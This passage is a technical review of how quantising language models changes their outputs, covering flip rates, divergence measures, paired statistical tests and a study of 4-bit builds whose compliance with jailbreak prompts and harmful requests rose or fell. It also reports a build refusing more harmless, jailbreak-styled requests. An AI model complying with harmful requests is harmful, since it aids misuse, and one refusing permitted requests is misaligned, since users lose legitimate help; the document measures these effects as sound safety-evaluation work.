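The 8-bit copy differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of answers, but its accuracy was almost identical. At 6 bits, nearly one answer in six changed, and accuracy did not fall. At 3 bits, the model's answers were no better than guesses.

#### Correctness agreement

A later version of the argument comes from Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. They propose *correctness agreement*, the share of questions that the original and the build both answer correctly. In the invented example it is 57%. Accuracy alone says little about it. If both models score 60%, their agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The share of answers that switch between right and wrong is

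**original's accuracy + build's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement,**

so in that case it can be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

Correctness agreement is easy to misread because it also falls when both models are wrong. The highest value in the paper is 68.2%, for a 6-bit build of Mistral-7B on school science questions, which the paper interprets as a flip rate of 31.8%. But the original model scored 80.8% and the build 71.0%, so 12.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a total of only 15.4%. The rest of the 31.8% is the 16.4% of questions that both models got wrong.

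Even 15.4% probably overstates the effect of quantisation. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits and 64.5% at 4 bits, while Vicuna-7B rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits. Nearly all the change appears between the original and the 8-bit build, even though rounding errors are smaller at 8 bits than at 4. Perplexity shows the same jump. More likely, the originals ran with different software or scoring from the builds, which would make every comparison with them unreliable. Publishing all four counts (both right, both wrong, lost and gained) for an 8-bit build as well as the 4-bit one makes such problems much easier to spot.

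### Why close decisions change

To explain which answers flip, Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answer options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, which is why wrong answers changed more often.

The same pattern holds for single tokens. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Precision on Demand*, had an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B write solutions to 150 school mathematics problems. A 4-bit copy then predicted each next token in those solutions. Its first choice differed from the 8-bit copy's at 3.79% of the 36,724 positions. Given one position that flipped and one that did not, the flipped one had the smaller margin about 96% of the time. The 15% of positions with the smallest margins contained 94% of the flips. These margins came from the 4-bit copy, so someone who has only that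 copy can estimate which of its choices are likely to have flipped.

Margins matter even without quantisation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats, bf16 and float16. With TinyLlama-1.1B, the median margin was about 0.00001 at the point where two replies diverged, against 5.9 in replies that stayed the same. Both groups accumulated similar numerical error, so the margin determined which replies changed. Similarly, in bias tests, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen) found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change after quantisation than confident ones.

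### Measuring how far the probabilities moved

A flip count ignores changes that stop just short of altering the first choice. Two common measures use all the probabilities instead. If the original gives token *v* the probability *p(v)* and the build gives it *q(v)*, then

**total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|**

**KL divergence = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) ),**

where Σ means the sum over every token in the vocabulary. Total variation is the amount of probability that moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-probability that the build loses on tokens drawn from the original's own distribution. Its unit with natural logarithms is the *nat*.

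In the earlier yes-or-no example, rounding lowered the logit of "Yes" from 2.10 to 2.00. The two measures are then:

| Token | Original, *p* | Build, *q* | Half the difference | *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | 0.4665 | 0.4417 | 0.0124 | +0.02547 |
| No | 0.4393 | 0.4597 | 0.0102 | −0.01995 |
| It | 0.0942 | 0.0986 | 0.0022 | −0.00428 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | **0.0248** | **0.00124** |

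So 2.5% of the probability moved, the KL divergence is 0.00124 nats, and the first choice changed from "Yes" to "No". For a whole text, researchers average each measure over all positions.

#### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

If rounding had lowered the logit of "Yes" by 0.20 instead of 0.10, the margin would have moved twice as far. Total variation would have roughly doubled, to 0.0493, but KL would have quadrupled, to 0.00495. The relation between KL and flips follows from this difference:

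1. Doubling a small disturbance moves every margin about twice as far.
2. A token flips when its margin moves past zero. If small margins are spread fairly evenly, twice as many positions are now close enough to flip, so the number of flips doubles.
3. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive whenever they differ, in whichever direction. Zero disturbance is therefore the bottom of a smooth curve. The curve is flat there, so KL at first grows with the square of the disturbance.
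4. The square root of KL is then proportional to the disturbance, and so are the flips. Four times the KL means about twice as many flips.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives the second step as a formula:

**flip rate ≈ ½ × density of margins near zero × average movement of the margin.**

The factor of one half is there because a disturbance widens a margin as often as it narrows it. If 1% of positions have a margin below 0.1 nats, the density near zero is 0.1 per nat. If margins then change by an average of 0.2 nats in either direction, about 1% of tokens flip (½ × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01).

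### Reading a reported divergence as a number of flips

Felicio tested these relations on 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The copies were altered in nine ways, including plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, deleting weights or layers, and adding random noise. All copies of a model predicted the same fixed text, either the original's own replies or passages from Wikipedia, so the original and the copy received the same preceding tokens at each position.

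The flip rate was close to the average total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies, so an average total variation of 0.03 means that about 3% of tokens changed. This is an empirical pattern that holds over many positions. At a single position the token either flips or doesn't, and in the example above it flipped with a total variation of only 0.025. The proven upper limit on the flip rate is several times higher than the rate observed in the copies.

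*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) had already compared quantised models by total variation, but most reports give KL, which is harder to convert into a number of flips. For one model on one text, flips rose roughly with the square root of KL. But the number of flips for a given root varied fourfold across models and texts, mainly because the root is taken after KL has been averaged over tokens. Suppose two texts both have an average KL of 0.01. If every token in the first has a KL of 0.01, the roots average 0.1. If a tenth of the tokens in the second have 0.1 and the rest have zero, the roots average 0.032. The second text would then have about a third as many flips for the same reported KL. Solutions to mathematics problems resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain, while ordinary prose is closer to the first.

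This matters when someone compares a KL figure from one report with a figure from another. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence:

| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
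| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL therefore works well for ranking builds of one model on one text, but comparing two models requires total variation or a direct count of flips.

Because the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL, an improvement in KL makes the reduction in flips look larger than it is. Google trained versions of Gemma-3 to tolerate 4-bit rounding. When rounded, these versions had 29% to 57% of the KL of the ordinary models, but 55% to 77% of the flips.

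*Precision on Demand* provides an independent check of the square-root rule on a smaller model. It reports an average KL of 0.0203 nats between the 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Felicio's typical flip rate for school mathematics is 0.22 times the square root of KL, which predicts flips at 3.1% of positions, compared with the measured rate of 3.8%.

#### Where the conversion fails

Felicio registered predictions before testing new material. On Python code, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested, which were also in the main study. Several predictions about KL failed on the same code, including that different kinds of compression would follow one curve. A second test used three new models, with real quantisation software and released files as well as simulated rounding. The ratio stayed within the expected range for 37 of the 38 real builds,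 but on code the typical ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.99 for Granite-3.3-8B. Total variation can therefore overstate the number of flips on code by about a tenth.

At 2 bits, between 94% and 100% of tokens changed. The square-root rule fails here because the flip rate can't exceed 100% as KL grows, but total variation still gave the flip rate to within about 25%. The square-root rule starts to lose accuracy at a KL of roughly 0.25 nats. Most plainly rounded 4-bit copies were below that, but some reached 0.75.

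Logits in bf16 have so few digits that the two leading tokens tied exactly at about 1% of positions, and at up to 6% for some models and texts. When quantisation disturbs the logits very little, as in an 8-bit build, these ties can account for most of the flips. Computing the final layer in float32 avoids the ties.

An evaluator who can run both models on the same text should count flips directly, which takes no more work than computing a divergence. The conversions are useful for reading other people's results.

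### What fixed text leaves out

Scoring on fixed text gives the quantised model the same preceding tokens as the original at every step, so it doesn't measure how errors accumulate when the model writes a reply freely. *Mix-Quant* (2026) gives this accumulation as a reason to generate text at high precision.

In *Precision on Demand*, if the 3.79% flip rate had applied evenly to every position, half of the 4-bit copy's replies would have separated from the 8-bit copy's by about the eighteenth token. In free generation, half had separated by about the second token. Tokens are especially likely to flip at the start of a reply, probably because there are many acceptable ways to begin, and an average over the whole text hides this.

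Many of these changes are harmless. For example, in one solution, after the words "We are told that a candle", the 8-bit copy started bold text and the 4-bit copy wrote "melts". Other changes are harmful, and the 4-bit copy solved 55.3% of the problems, compared with 64.0% for the 8-bit copy, although with 150 problems this difference is only borderline significant.

How much a changed token affects the result depends on the task. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between the two 16-bit formats, only 26% of its answers to programming exercises had identical text, but 98% had the same outcome when the code ran, because a working function can be written in many ways. In school mathematics, where one wrong number can make every later step wrong, 19% of final answers switched between right and wrong. Evaluators therefore need to count changes in the outcome they are measuring as well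 as changes in wording.

Flip rates are also hard to compare across studies that count different units. At 4 bits, Qwen3-0.6B changed 3.79% of tokens in one of the studies above and 50.6% of multiple-choice answers in the other. The second study quantised weights in longer groups, which is coarser, but the tasks differ too. The preceding text nearly determines most tokens in a written solution, while a small model choosing between four letters is often close to guessing.

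### Does disagreement between two precisions reveal an error?

If unsure answers flip more often, a flip might be a sign that the answer is wrong. Khan and T tested this with the copies of Qwen3-0.6B described above and with the larger Qwen3-1.7B. The 8-bit copy answered each question, and a lower-precision copy received the same prompt. The warning score was the total probability that the lower-precision copy gave to the options the 8-bit copy had not chosen.

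They measured each score by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their baseline was the *entropy* of the 8-bit copy's probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several options and can be computed without a second copy.

| Warning score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---:|---:|
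| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after reordering the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The score from running a second copy at a different precision was no better than the entropy of the first copy's probabilities. The two scores ranked the smaller model's questions in a very similar order, so the second copy added little information, and combining the scores raised the smaller model's result by only 0.009. Asking the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better, perhaps because it exposes answers that depend on position.

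Random noise of the same size as 4-bit rounding error warned of wrong answers about as well as the rounding itself, although the results varied a lot between draws of the noise. With a 3-bit copy, one measure of disagreement became misleading, because a copy whose answers are nearly random disagrees most with confident answers, which are more often right. The study covers only two small models, plain rounding and multiple-choice questions, so better quantisers might give a somewhat stronger signal. But these results give little reason to assume that a flipped answer is wrong.

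### The amount of change is not its direction

Flip rates, KL and total variation all measure how much a build differs from its original. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate this from whether the differences help or hurt. On a test with right and wrong answers,

**build's score = original's score + (answers gained − answers lost) / number of questions.**

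In the invented example, 28 gains and 30 losses lowered the score by 0.2 points. Those 58 flips could have produced any score from 54.2%, if all were losses, to 65.8%, if all were gains. Likewise, a build that changes many refusal decisions may refuse more often, less often or equally often.

Nikolić and colleagues measured 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2, a 24-billion-weight coding model. Across all builds, those with a higher KL tended to have lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the builds closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was significant. In that group, KL still correlated with the number of answers gained and lost, at 0.94 and 0.55.

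The first result is partly circular, because the paper set the limit of that group at a KL below which the correlation with scores was not significant. But the result was much the same when the paper grouped builds by benchmark score instead. Each group had only 16 to 22 builds, too few to rule out a modest relationship. A high KL is still a good warning of damage, since KL predicted scores well among the worst builds. A slightly lower KL is poor evidence that one good build is better than another.

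Nearly equal numbers of flips can affect accuracy very differently. Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B at the same KL divergence and almost the same flip rate on school mathematics. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

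## Testing whether a behaviour shifted and whether the rounding caused it

The *shift* is the net change in a rate between a build and its original on the same prompts. It shows, for example, whether the build refuses more or fewer requests. A clear shift may come from the build's particular rounding errors, or any change of that size to the weights might have had the same effect.

Kaya separated these explanations for refusal in a November 2026 study of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, chat models with three to four billion weights. Kaya pre-registered the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry. The main 4-bit builds used mlx-lm's default format, which is plain rounding in groups of 64 weights.

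The study had two settings. In the *free-reply* setting, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply. In the *started-reply* setting, it received one of 562 harmful requests and the beginning of a compliant reply, which it then continued. A larger language model, the judge, labelled whether the reply complied with the prompt.

### Comparing replies to the same prompts

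In the free-reply setting, Llama-3.2-3B gave these results:

| | 4-bit build complies | 4-bit build does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original complies | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original does not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

Compliance fell by 10.3 points, from 45.0% to 34.8%. Only the 67 prompts whose label changed affect this figure, and 54 of them changed away from compliance while 13 changed towards it. If rounding had no tendency in either direction, each of the 67 would have been equally likely to change either way. Under that assumption, the *exact McNemar test* gives a probability of about one in two million for a split at least this uneven.

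The exact test is conservative. With up to 100 pairs and a 5% threshold, it wrongly finds a difference in barely more than 3% of cases, according to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013). The paper recommends the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. For a split of 16 to 6, the exact test gives 0.053 and the mid-p version gives 0.035, so only the mid-p result falls below the 0.05 threshold. For a split of 54 to 13, the choice of test makes no practical difference.

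The size of the shift needs a margin of error as well. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of prompts that changed in each direction and *N* is the total, the variance formula in Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, gives

**standard error = √[ (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ] / √N.**

For Llama, the standard error is √(0.1675 − 0.0105) / √400 = 0.0198, or about 2 points. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a 95% interval from about −14 to −6 points, which matches the one Kaya obtained by resampling the prompts.

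If the evaluator treated the two runs as separate samples instead of pairing them by prompt, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 1,200 prompts instead of 400. Pairing helps because most prompts get the same label from both models, so a hard or easy prompt moves both rates together. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2 in a typical accuracy comparison, with scores near 50% and a tenth of the items changing. The paired standard error covers only the choice of prompts, not mistakes by the judge or differences between 4-bit builds.

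### Using an 8-bit build as a null

Before testing the 4-bit builds, Kaya measured how many labels changed at 8 bits, where rounding errors are much smaller. These are the results in the started-reply setting:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8-bit: replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| 8-bit: labels changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit: shift in harmful replies (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
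| 4-bit: labels changed | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 4-bit: shift in harmful replies (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

The 8-bit builds changed 3% to 10% of the labels, but none of their shifts differed significantly from zero. So 10% of the labels can change while the rate stays about the same. A researcher who tested only a 4-bit build and saw that many labels change might report that quantisation had damaged the model's safety. The 4-bit build of Llama changed 104 labels in this setting, 52 in each direction.

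Many of these replies are close decisions between complying and refusing, and rounding changes close decisions most easily. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a decision model before quantisation gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions. Those questions produced all of the changed answers in an 8-bit llama.cpp build and 90% of them in a Q4_K_M build.

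Random sampling changes labels too. When Kaya sampled replies instead of using greedy decoding, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of labels, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%. In the started-reply setting, the 4-bit Llama differed from the original hardly more than a second run of the original did. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%.

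Similar numbers of flips can accompany different changes in accuracy, as in Felicio's comparison. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 benchmark items and compared two uses of an 8-bit floating-point format. Applying it to the model changed 8.7% of scores and left accuracy the same. Applying it to the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, and to the attention calculations that use them, changed 9.0% of scores and caused a highly significant 0.8-point loss of accuracy. Even without quantisation, rerunning the model or moving it to other software or hardware changed 1.3% to 2.8% of scores, with no significant loss of accuracy.

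An 8-bit build can still change behaviour slightly. In llama.cpp, the 8-bit Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 2.8 points lower than the 16-bit version's, with a p-value of 0.027. This was one of four comparisons, and running more tests makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. The *Holm correction* allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Here it gives 0.11, which is not significant. In mlx-lm, the 8-bit build shifted compliance on the same prompts by −1.3 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.0. The shift of −10.3 at 4 bits is far outside that range.

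### Showing that a rate did not change

A non-significant result is not evidence that nothing changed. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that it can mean there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one. Someone who tested only ten prompts would rarely find a significant shift in any model.

*Equivalence testing* starts from the assumption that the behaviour shifted enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule that out. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest shift that would be too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a shift above the upper limit, and another whether they rule out a shift below the lower limit. If both succeed at the 5% level, the original and the quantised build count as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence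 interval for the shift to lie inside the margin.

Kaya chose an equivalence margin of ±5 points. In the started-reply setting, the judge's labels gave Llama a shift of 0.0 points, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0. This interval falls within the margin, which establishes equivalence. Kaya's own labels gave a shift of +0.7 points. Neither shift is significant, but the interval from Kaya's labels runs from −9.1 to +10.7, so it doesn't rule out a shift of more than five points.

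Several of the free-reply results are inconclusive in this way. Qwen2.5-3B shifted by −2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +2.0. The matching 90% interval would run from about −5.8 to +1.3, slightly beyond the margin. Qwen3-4B shifted by +3.8 points, and its 90% interval would reach almost +7.

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many prompts an equivalence test needs. If the true shift is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires roughly

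**N = 8.6 × (share of labels that change) / margin².**

If 16.75% of labels change, as they did for Llama on the jailbreak prompts, a margin of 5 points needs about 570 prompts and a margin of 2 points needs about 3,600. The planning tables in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) use 6.2 instead of 8.6. This gives a chance of only about 60%, not the stated 80%, because the estimate can miss the margin on either side.

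An evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they can choose one that the data happen to satisfy. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had a margin stated in advance.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

#### Qwen2.5-3B continues more harmful replies

In the started-reply setting, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. This increase of 6.2 points (95% interval +2.8 to +9.8) remained significant after correction. On the jailbreak prompts, where the model wrote the whole reply, the rate did not change significantly.

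Kaya also labelled replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels give a much larger shift of +19.4 points, but with a wide interval, from +6.0 to +33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya labelled every pair on which the judge's two labels differed, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge found neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 represents about 16 pairs, so a few labels can change the estimate substantially.

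Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge comes from unfinished replies. Generation stopped after 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached that limit. The judge usually counted a reply only if it contained the harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. They disagreed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones.

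Truncation probably affects the size of the shift more than its direction. On a subset of 150 requests, tripling the length limit changed the shift from +4.0 to +6.0 points. The shift was +6.1 points among the pairs with two complete replies, but there were only 33 of these and the interval includes zero. There was also a rise, of 11.0 points, when measured with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. There was only one human annotator, so we can't tell how far another person would have agreed, and the direction of the shift is much better established than its size.

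#### Llama-3.2-3B complies with fewer jailbreak prompts

Llama's 10.3-point drop in compliance on the jailbreak prompts was not checked against human labels, but it appeared under several variations. With Llama Guard as the judge, the drop was 7.2 points. Tripling the length limit on a subset left the drop there unchanged at 10.7 points. Compliance also fell by 5.0 points on a separate collection of harmful requests. Llama's MXFP4 build had a larger drop on the jailbreak prompts, 16.0 points.

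Kaya first noticed the drop on 200 development prompts, where it was 14.5 points, and then tested it on the 400 new ones. On the same development prompts, Qwen3-4B became 10.0 points more compliant (p = 0.0002). On the new prompts, the increase was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction. Effects that stand out in a first sample are often partly luck, so they tend to shrink when retested.

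Qwen3-4B therefore had no significant shift in either of the main tests. In the separate collection, however, the 4-bit build complied with requests 3.8 points more often, with an interval from +1.8 to +6.0, so the model can't be called unchanged.

The two settings differed in both their prompts and how the reply began. To separate these factors, Kaya reran the jailbreak prompts with the start of each reply already written. Llama's shift nearly disappeared (−1.3 points), so on these prompts it depends on the model writing its own opening. Qwen2.5-3B had no significant shift here either, so its increase in the main test may depend on the type of request as well as the opening.

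### Two simpler explanations

The builds that lost the most quality were not the ones that shifted the most. They should have been if quantisation weakened a model in general and refusal deteriorated along with everything else. Kaya measured quality by the loss on the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the MXFP4 build had the largest increase in loss of any working build, 0.265, but shifted by only −0.7 points in the started-reply setting. The default build's loss increased by 0.144, and it shifted by +6.2 points. Llama's default build had the smallest increase in loss of the three models, 0.038, and the largest shift in the free-reply setting.

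This is evidence against general weakening, but the quality measure is narrow. It favours the original model because that model wrote the replies, and Kaya didn't benchmark tasks such as mathematics or coding.

The 4-bit build of Llama refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before, at 16.8% compared with 17.2%. But its refusals of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Its lower compliance therefore seems to come from refusing that style more often, whether or not the request is harmful, rather than from recognising harmful requests better. This comparison was not part of the registered plan, and its p-value of 0.017 is uncorrected, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

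On the same jailbreak-style harmless requests, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell from 21.0% to 12.4%. An evaluator who tested only harmful prompts would have missed this change.

### Changing the pattern of the error but not its size

To test whether the particular rounding errors mattered, Kaya calculated the error on every weight and built altered versions of it. Each altered version went back onto the original 16-bit weights to make a new model. Applied to the eight weights from the beginning of this report, the alterations work like this:

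- **The real error** contains −0.02, +0.01, −0.04, 0, −0.02, −0.02, +0.04 and +0.03. The third weight goes from 0.04 to 0.00.
- **The reversed error** has every sign changed, so the third weight goes from 0.04 to 0.08.
- **A shuffled error** has the same eight values in a different order, so each weight may receive an error that belonged to another.
- **Random noise** replaces the values with draws from a bell curve, scaled so that the squared errors have the same total. For these eight weights, that total is 0.0054, though Kaya matched it over whole rows of a weight matrix.
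- **A scaled error** is half or twice the real one, so the third weight becomes 0.02 or −0.04.

Kaya first added the unaltered rounding error to each model's 16-bit weights. This reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama. That rules out the software for running 4-bit weights as the main cause, because these models did not use it. An earlier test on 150 prompts had given +0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with +4.7 for the real 4-bit build. Kaya judged that sample too small to tell the two apart and repeated the test on every prompt.

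For each model, the table gives the shift from the original in the setting where the 4-bit build had shifted. The last column gives the increase in Llama's loss.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, started reply | Llama-3.2-3B, free reply | Llama's increase in loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066–0.069 |
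| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061–0.067 |
| Halved | +2.7 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

#### Reversing the error

If Llama became less compliant whenever something disturbed its weights, the reversed error would also have lowered compliance. Instead, the estimate has the opposite sign in both models. Neither reversed build differs significantly from the original by itself, but both differ clearly from the real build. The pair of results splits the shift into two parts:

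**part that reverses with the error = ½ (real shift − reversed shift)**

**part that stays the same = ½ (real shift + reversed shift).**

Most of each shift depends on the signs of the errors. This part is −7.0 points for Llama and +4.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. The remaining parts, −3.3 and +1.6 points, may be a general reaction to disturbance, which would account for up to a third of Llama's shift.

#### Shuffling the error or replacing it with noise

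The shuffled builds test whether the set of error values in each group is enough to cause the shift. The noise builds keep only the overall size of the error. If size determined the direction, these six builds would have shifted the same way as the real one. Their average shift was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and both intervals include zero. The real builds differed from these averages by +5.8 and −9.1 points, and both of those intervals exclude zero. By Kaya's decision rule, the direction of both shifts is specific to the rounding error.

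Llama's results are less clear than the average suggests. Its three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, while the noise builds averaged +2.5. Part of the drop may come from something that shuffling preserves, such as the spread of error sizes within each group. With three builds of each kind, the pattern could also be due to chance.

Six random controls are also too few to show how unusual the real error is. The intervals above account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors. Llama's six controls have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so the real build lies only 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with 2.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya also built full sets of controls only for the two cases in which the real build had shifted, which makes the real error more likely to look extreme. Another random error of the same size might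 move refusal just as far. The controls are therefore evidence against each model having a fixed tendency to move in one direction, but they don't show that rounding changes refusal more than random errors do.

#### Scaling the error

As the rounding error increased from half to double its original size, both shifts grew steadily in the same direction. An accident in one build would be unlikely to produce this order, but the scaled builds are not independent tests because they all share the same error pattern and prompts. The trend also holds without the doubled builds, which are badly damaged.

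With the error halved, Llama's loss rose by only 0.005, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points (p = 0.002). An evaluator who checked only perplexity, a standard quality measure, would almost certainly have passed this model.

The formula for the increase in loss suggests why. It squares the errors, so halving them should cut the extra loss to about a quarter, though here it fell to an eighth. The trained model is at a minimum of the loss but not of the refusal rate, so the refusal rate can rise or fall in direct proportion to the error. Llama's shift in refusal rate fell only to a little over half its earlier size.

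### Earlier comparisons with random noise

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, had already compared quantisation with artificial errors of equal size, but they measured general performance. They disturbed the weights and activations of four older models by as much as 8-bit rounding would, then tested how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. The artificial errors did about as much damage as real rounding in the BLOOM family and considerably more in the LLaMA family.

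The shape of the random distribution made little difference, but it mattered a great deal which values got the largest errors. Errors proportional to the size of each value did the least harm, while giving the largest errors to the smallest values almost destroyed the models. Kaya later reversed, shuffled and scaled the real error, which Gong and colleagues had not done. These controls are especially informative for refusal, because a disturbance can raise or lower the refusal rate but usually only lowers accuracy.

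More recent work confirms that one random control is not enough. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave small Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders and measured how strongly the models favoured particular answer letters. For the original Qwen3-0.6B, 15% of answers would have had to move to another letter to make the spread even. Plain 4-bit rounding raised this to 53%. One sample of random noise as large as the rounding error left it at 15%, but another raised it to 37%. The first sample alone might have suggested that the whole increase was specific to rounding.

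Random noise can be a good model of *how many* decisions quantisation changes. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this on reward models, which score replies, by treating quantisation as random noise added to the margin between two options. Across 30 combinations of model and quantiser, at least 89% of the changed decisions had an original margin less than twice the typical size of the noise. The approach badly underestimated the changes for a Qwen2.5-3B judge with plain 4-bit rounding, predicting that 23.6% of decisions would change when 37.6% did.

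### Different quantisers at similar sizes

If the pattern of the errors matters, builds of the same size should be able to behave differently. Kaya compared these 4-bit builds:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, started reply | Llama-3.2-3B, free reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain rounding, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
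| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ had nearly the same effect as plain rounding on Qwen2.5-3B but no detectable effect on Llama. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by about half as much as plain rounding did, and the drop remained significant after correction. The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was unusable, with a loss more than nine nats per token above the original's, so Kaya left it out.

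Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of their labels. Kaya compared these builds with 16-bit versions that also ran in llama.cpp, so differences between programs do not affect the measured shifts. The extra bits do not explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B either, because an mlx-lm build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and produced 4.1 points more harmful replies than the original. The absence of a shift is less certain for Llama, because the 90% interval for Q4_K_M would extend slightly past +5 points.

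These results are not enough to choose Q4_K_M or AWQ as a generally safe method, because each entry comes from a single build. AWQ and GPTQ builds also depend on the sample text used to make them. Singh built 4-bit versions of four models with both methods, using five different samples from the same collection of web text. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. The benchmarks measured accuracy, but refusal may vary between samples in the same way. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds also used no importance matrix, so builds that use one could behave differently.

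The MXFP4 results complicate the idea that one particular error pattern caused Llama's shift. Kaya compared MXFP4's errors with those of plain rounding using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. The median across Llama's weight matrices was only 0.07, yet both builds greatly reduced compliance. Many unrelated patterns may shift refusal in the same direction by chance, or rounding errors may share some property that cosine similarity doesn't capture. The controls can't distinguish between these explanations.

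### Measuring refusal inside the model

Measuring a model's activations might show in advance which builds will shift. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. The further a model's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Kaya measured this distance, called the *projection*, just before each model began or continued its reply.

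In Qwen2.5-3B, changes in the projection matched the behaviour in only some of the tests. The 4-bit build lowered the projection by 0.80, the halved error by 0.36 and the doubled error by 2.16, while the reversed error raised it by 0.13, and these results fit the behaviour well. But one of the random-noise builds lowered it by 0.66 and the MXFP4 build by 0.61, and neither made the model significantly more compliant. On the jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build lowered the projection even more, by 1.42, with no significant change in behaviour.

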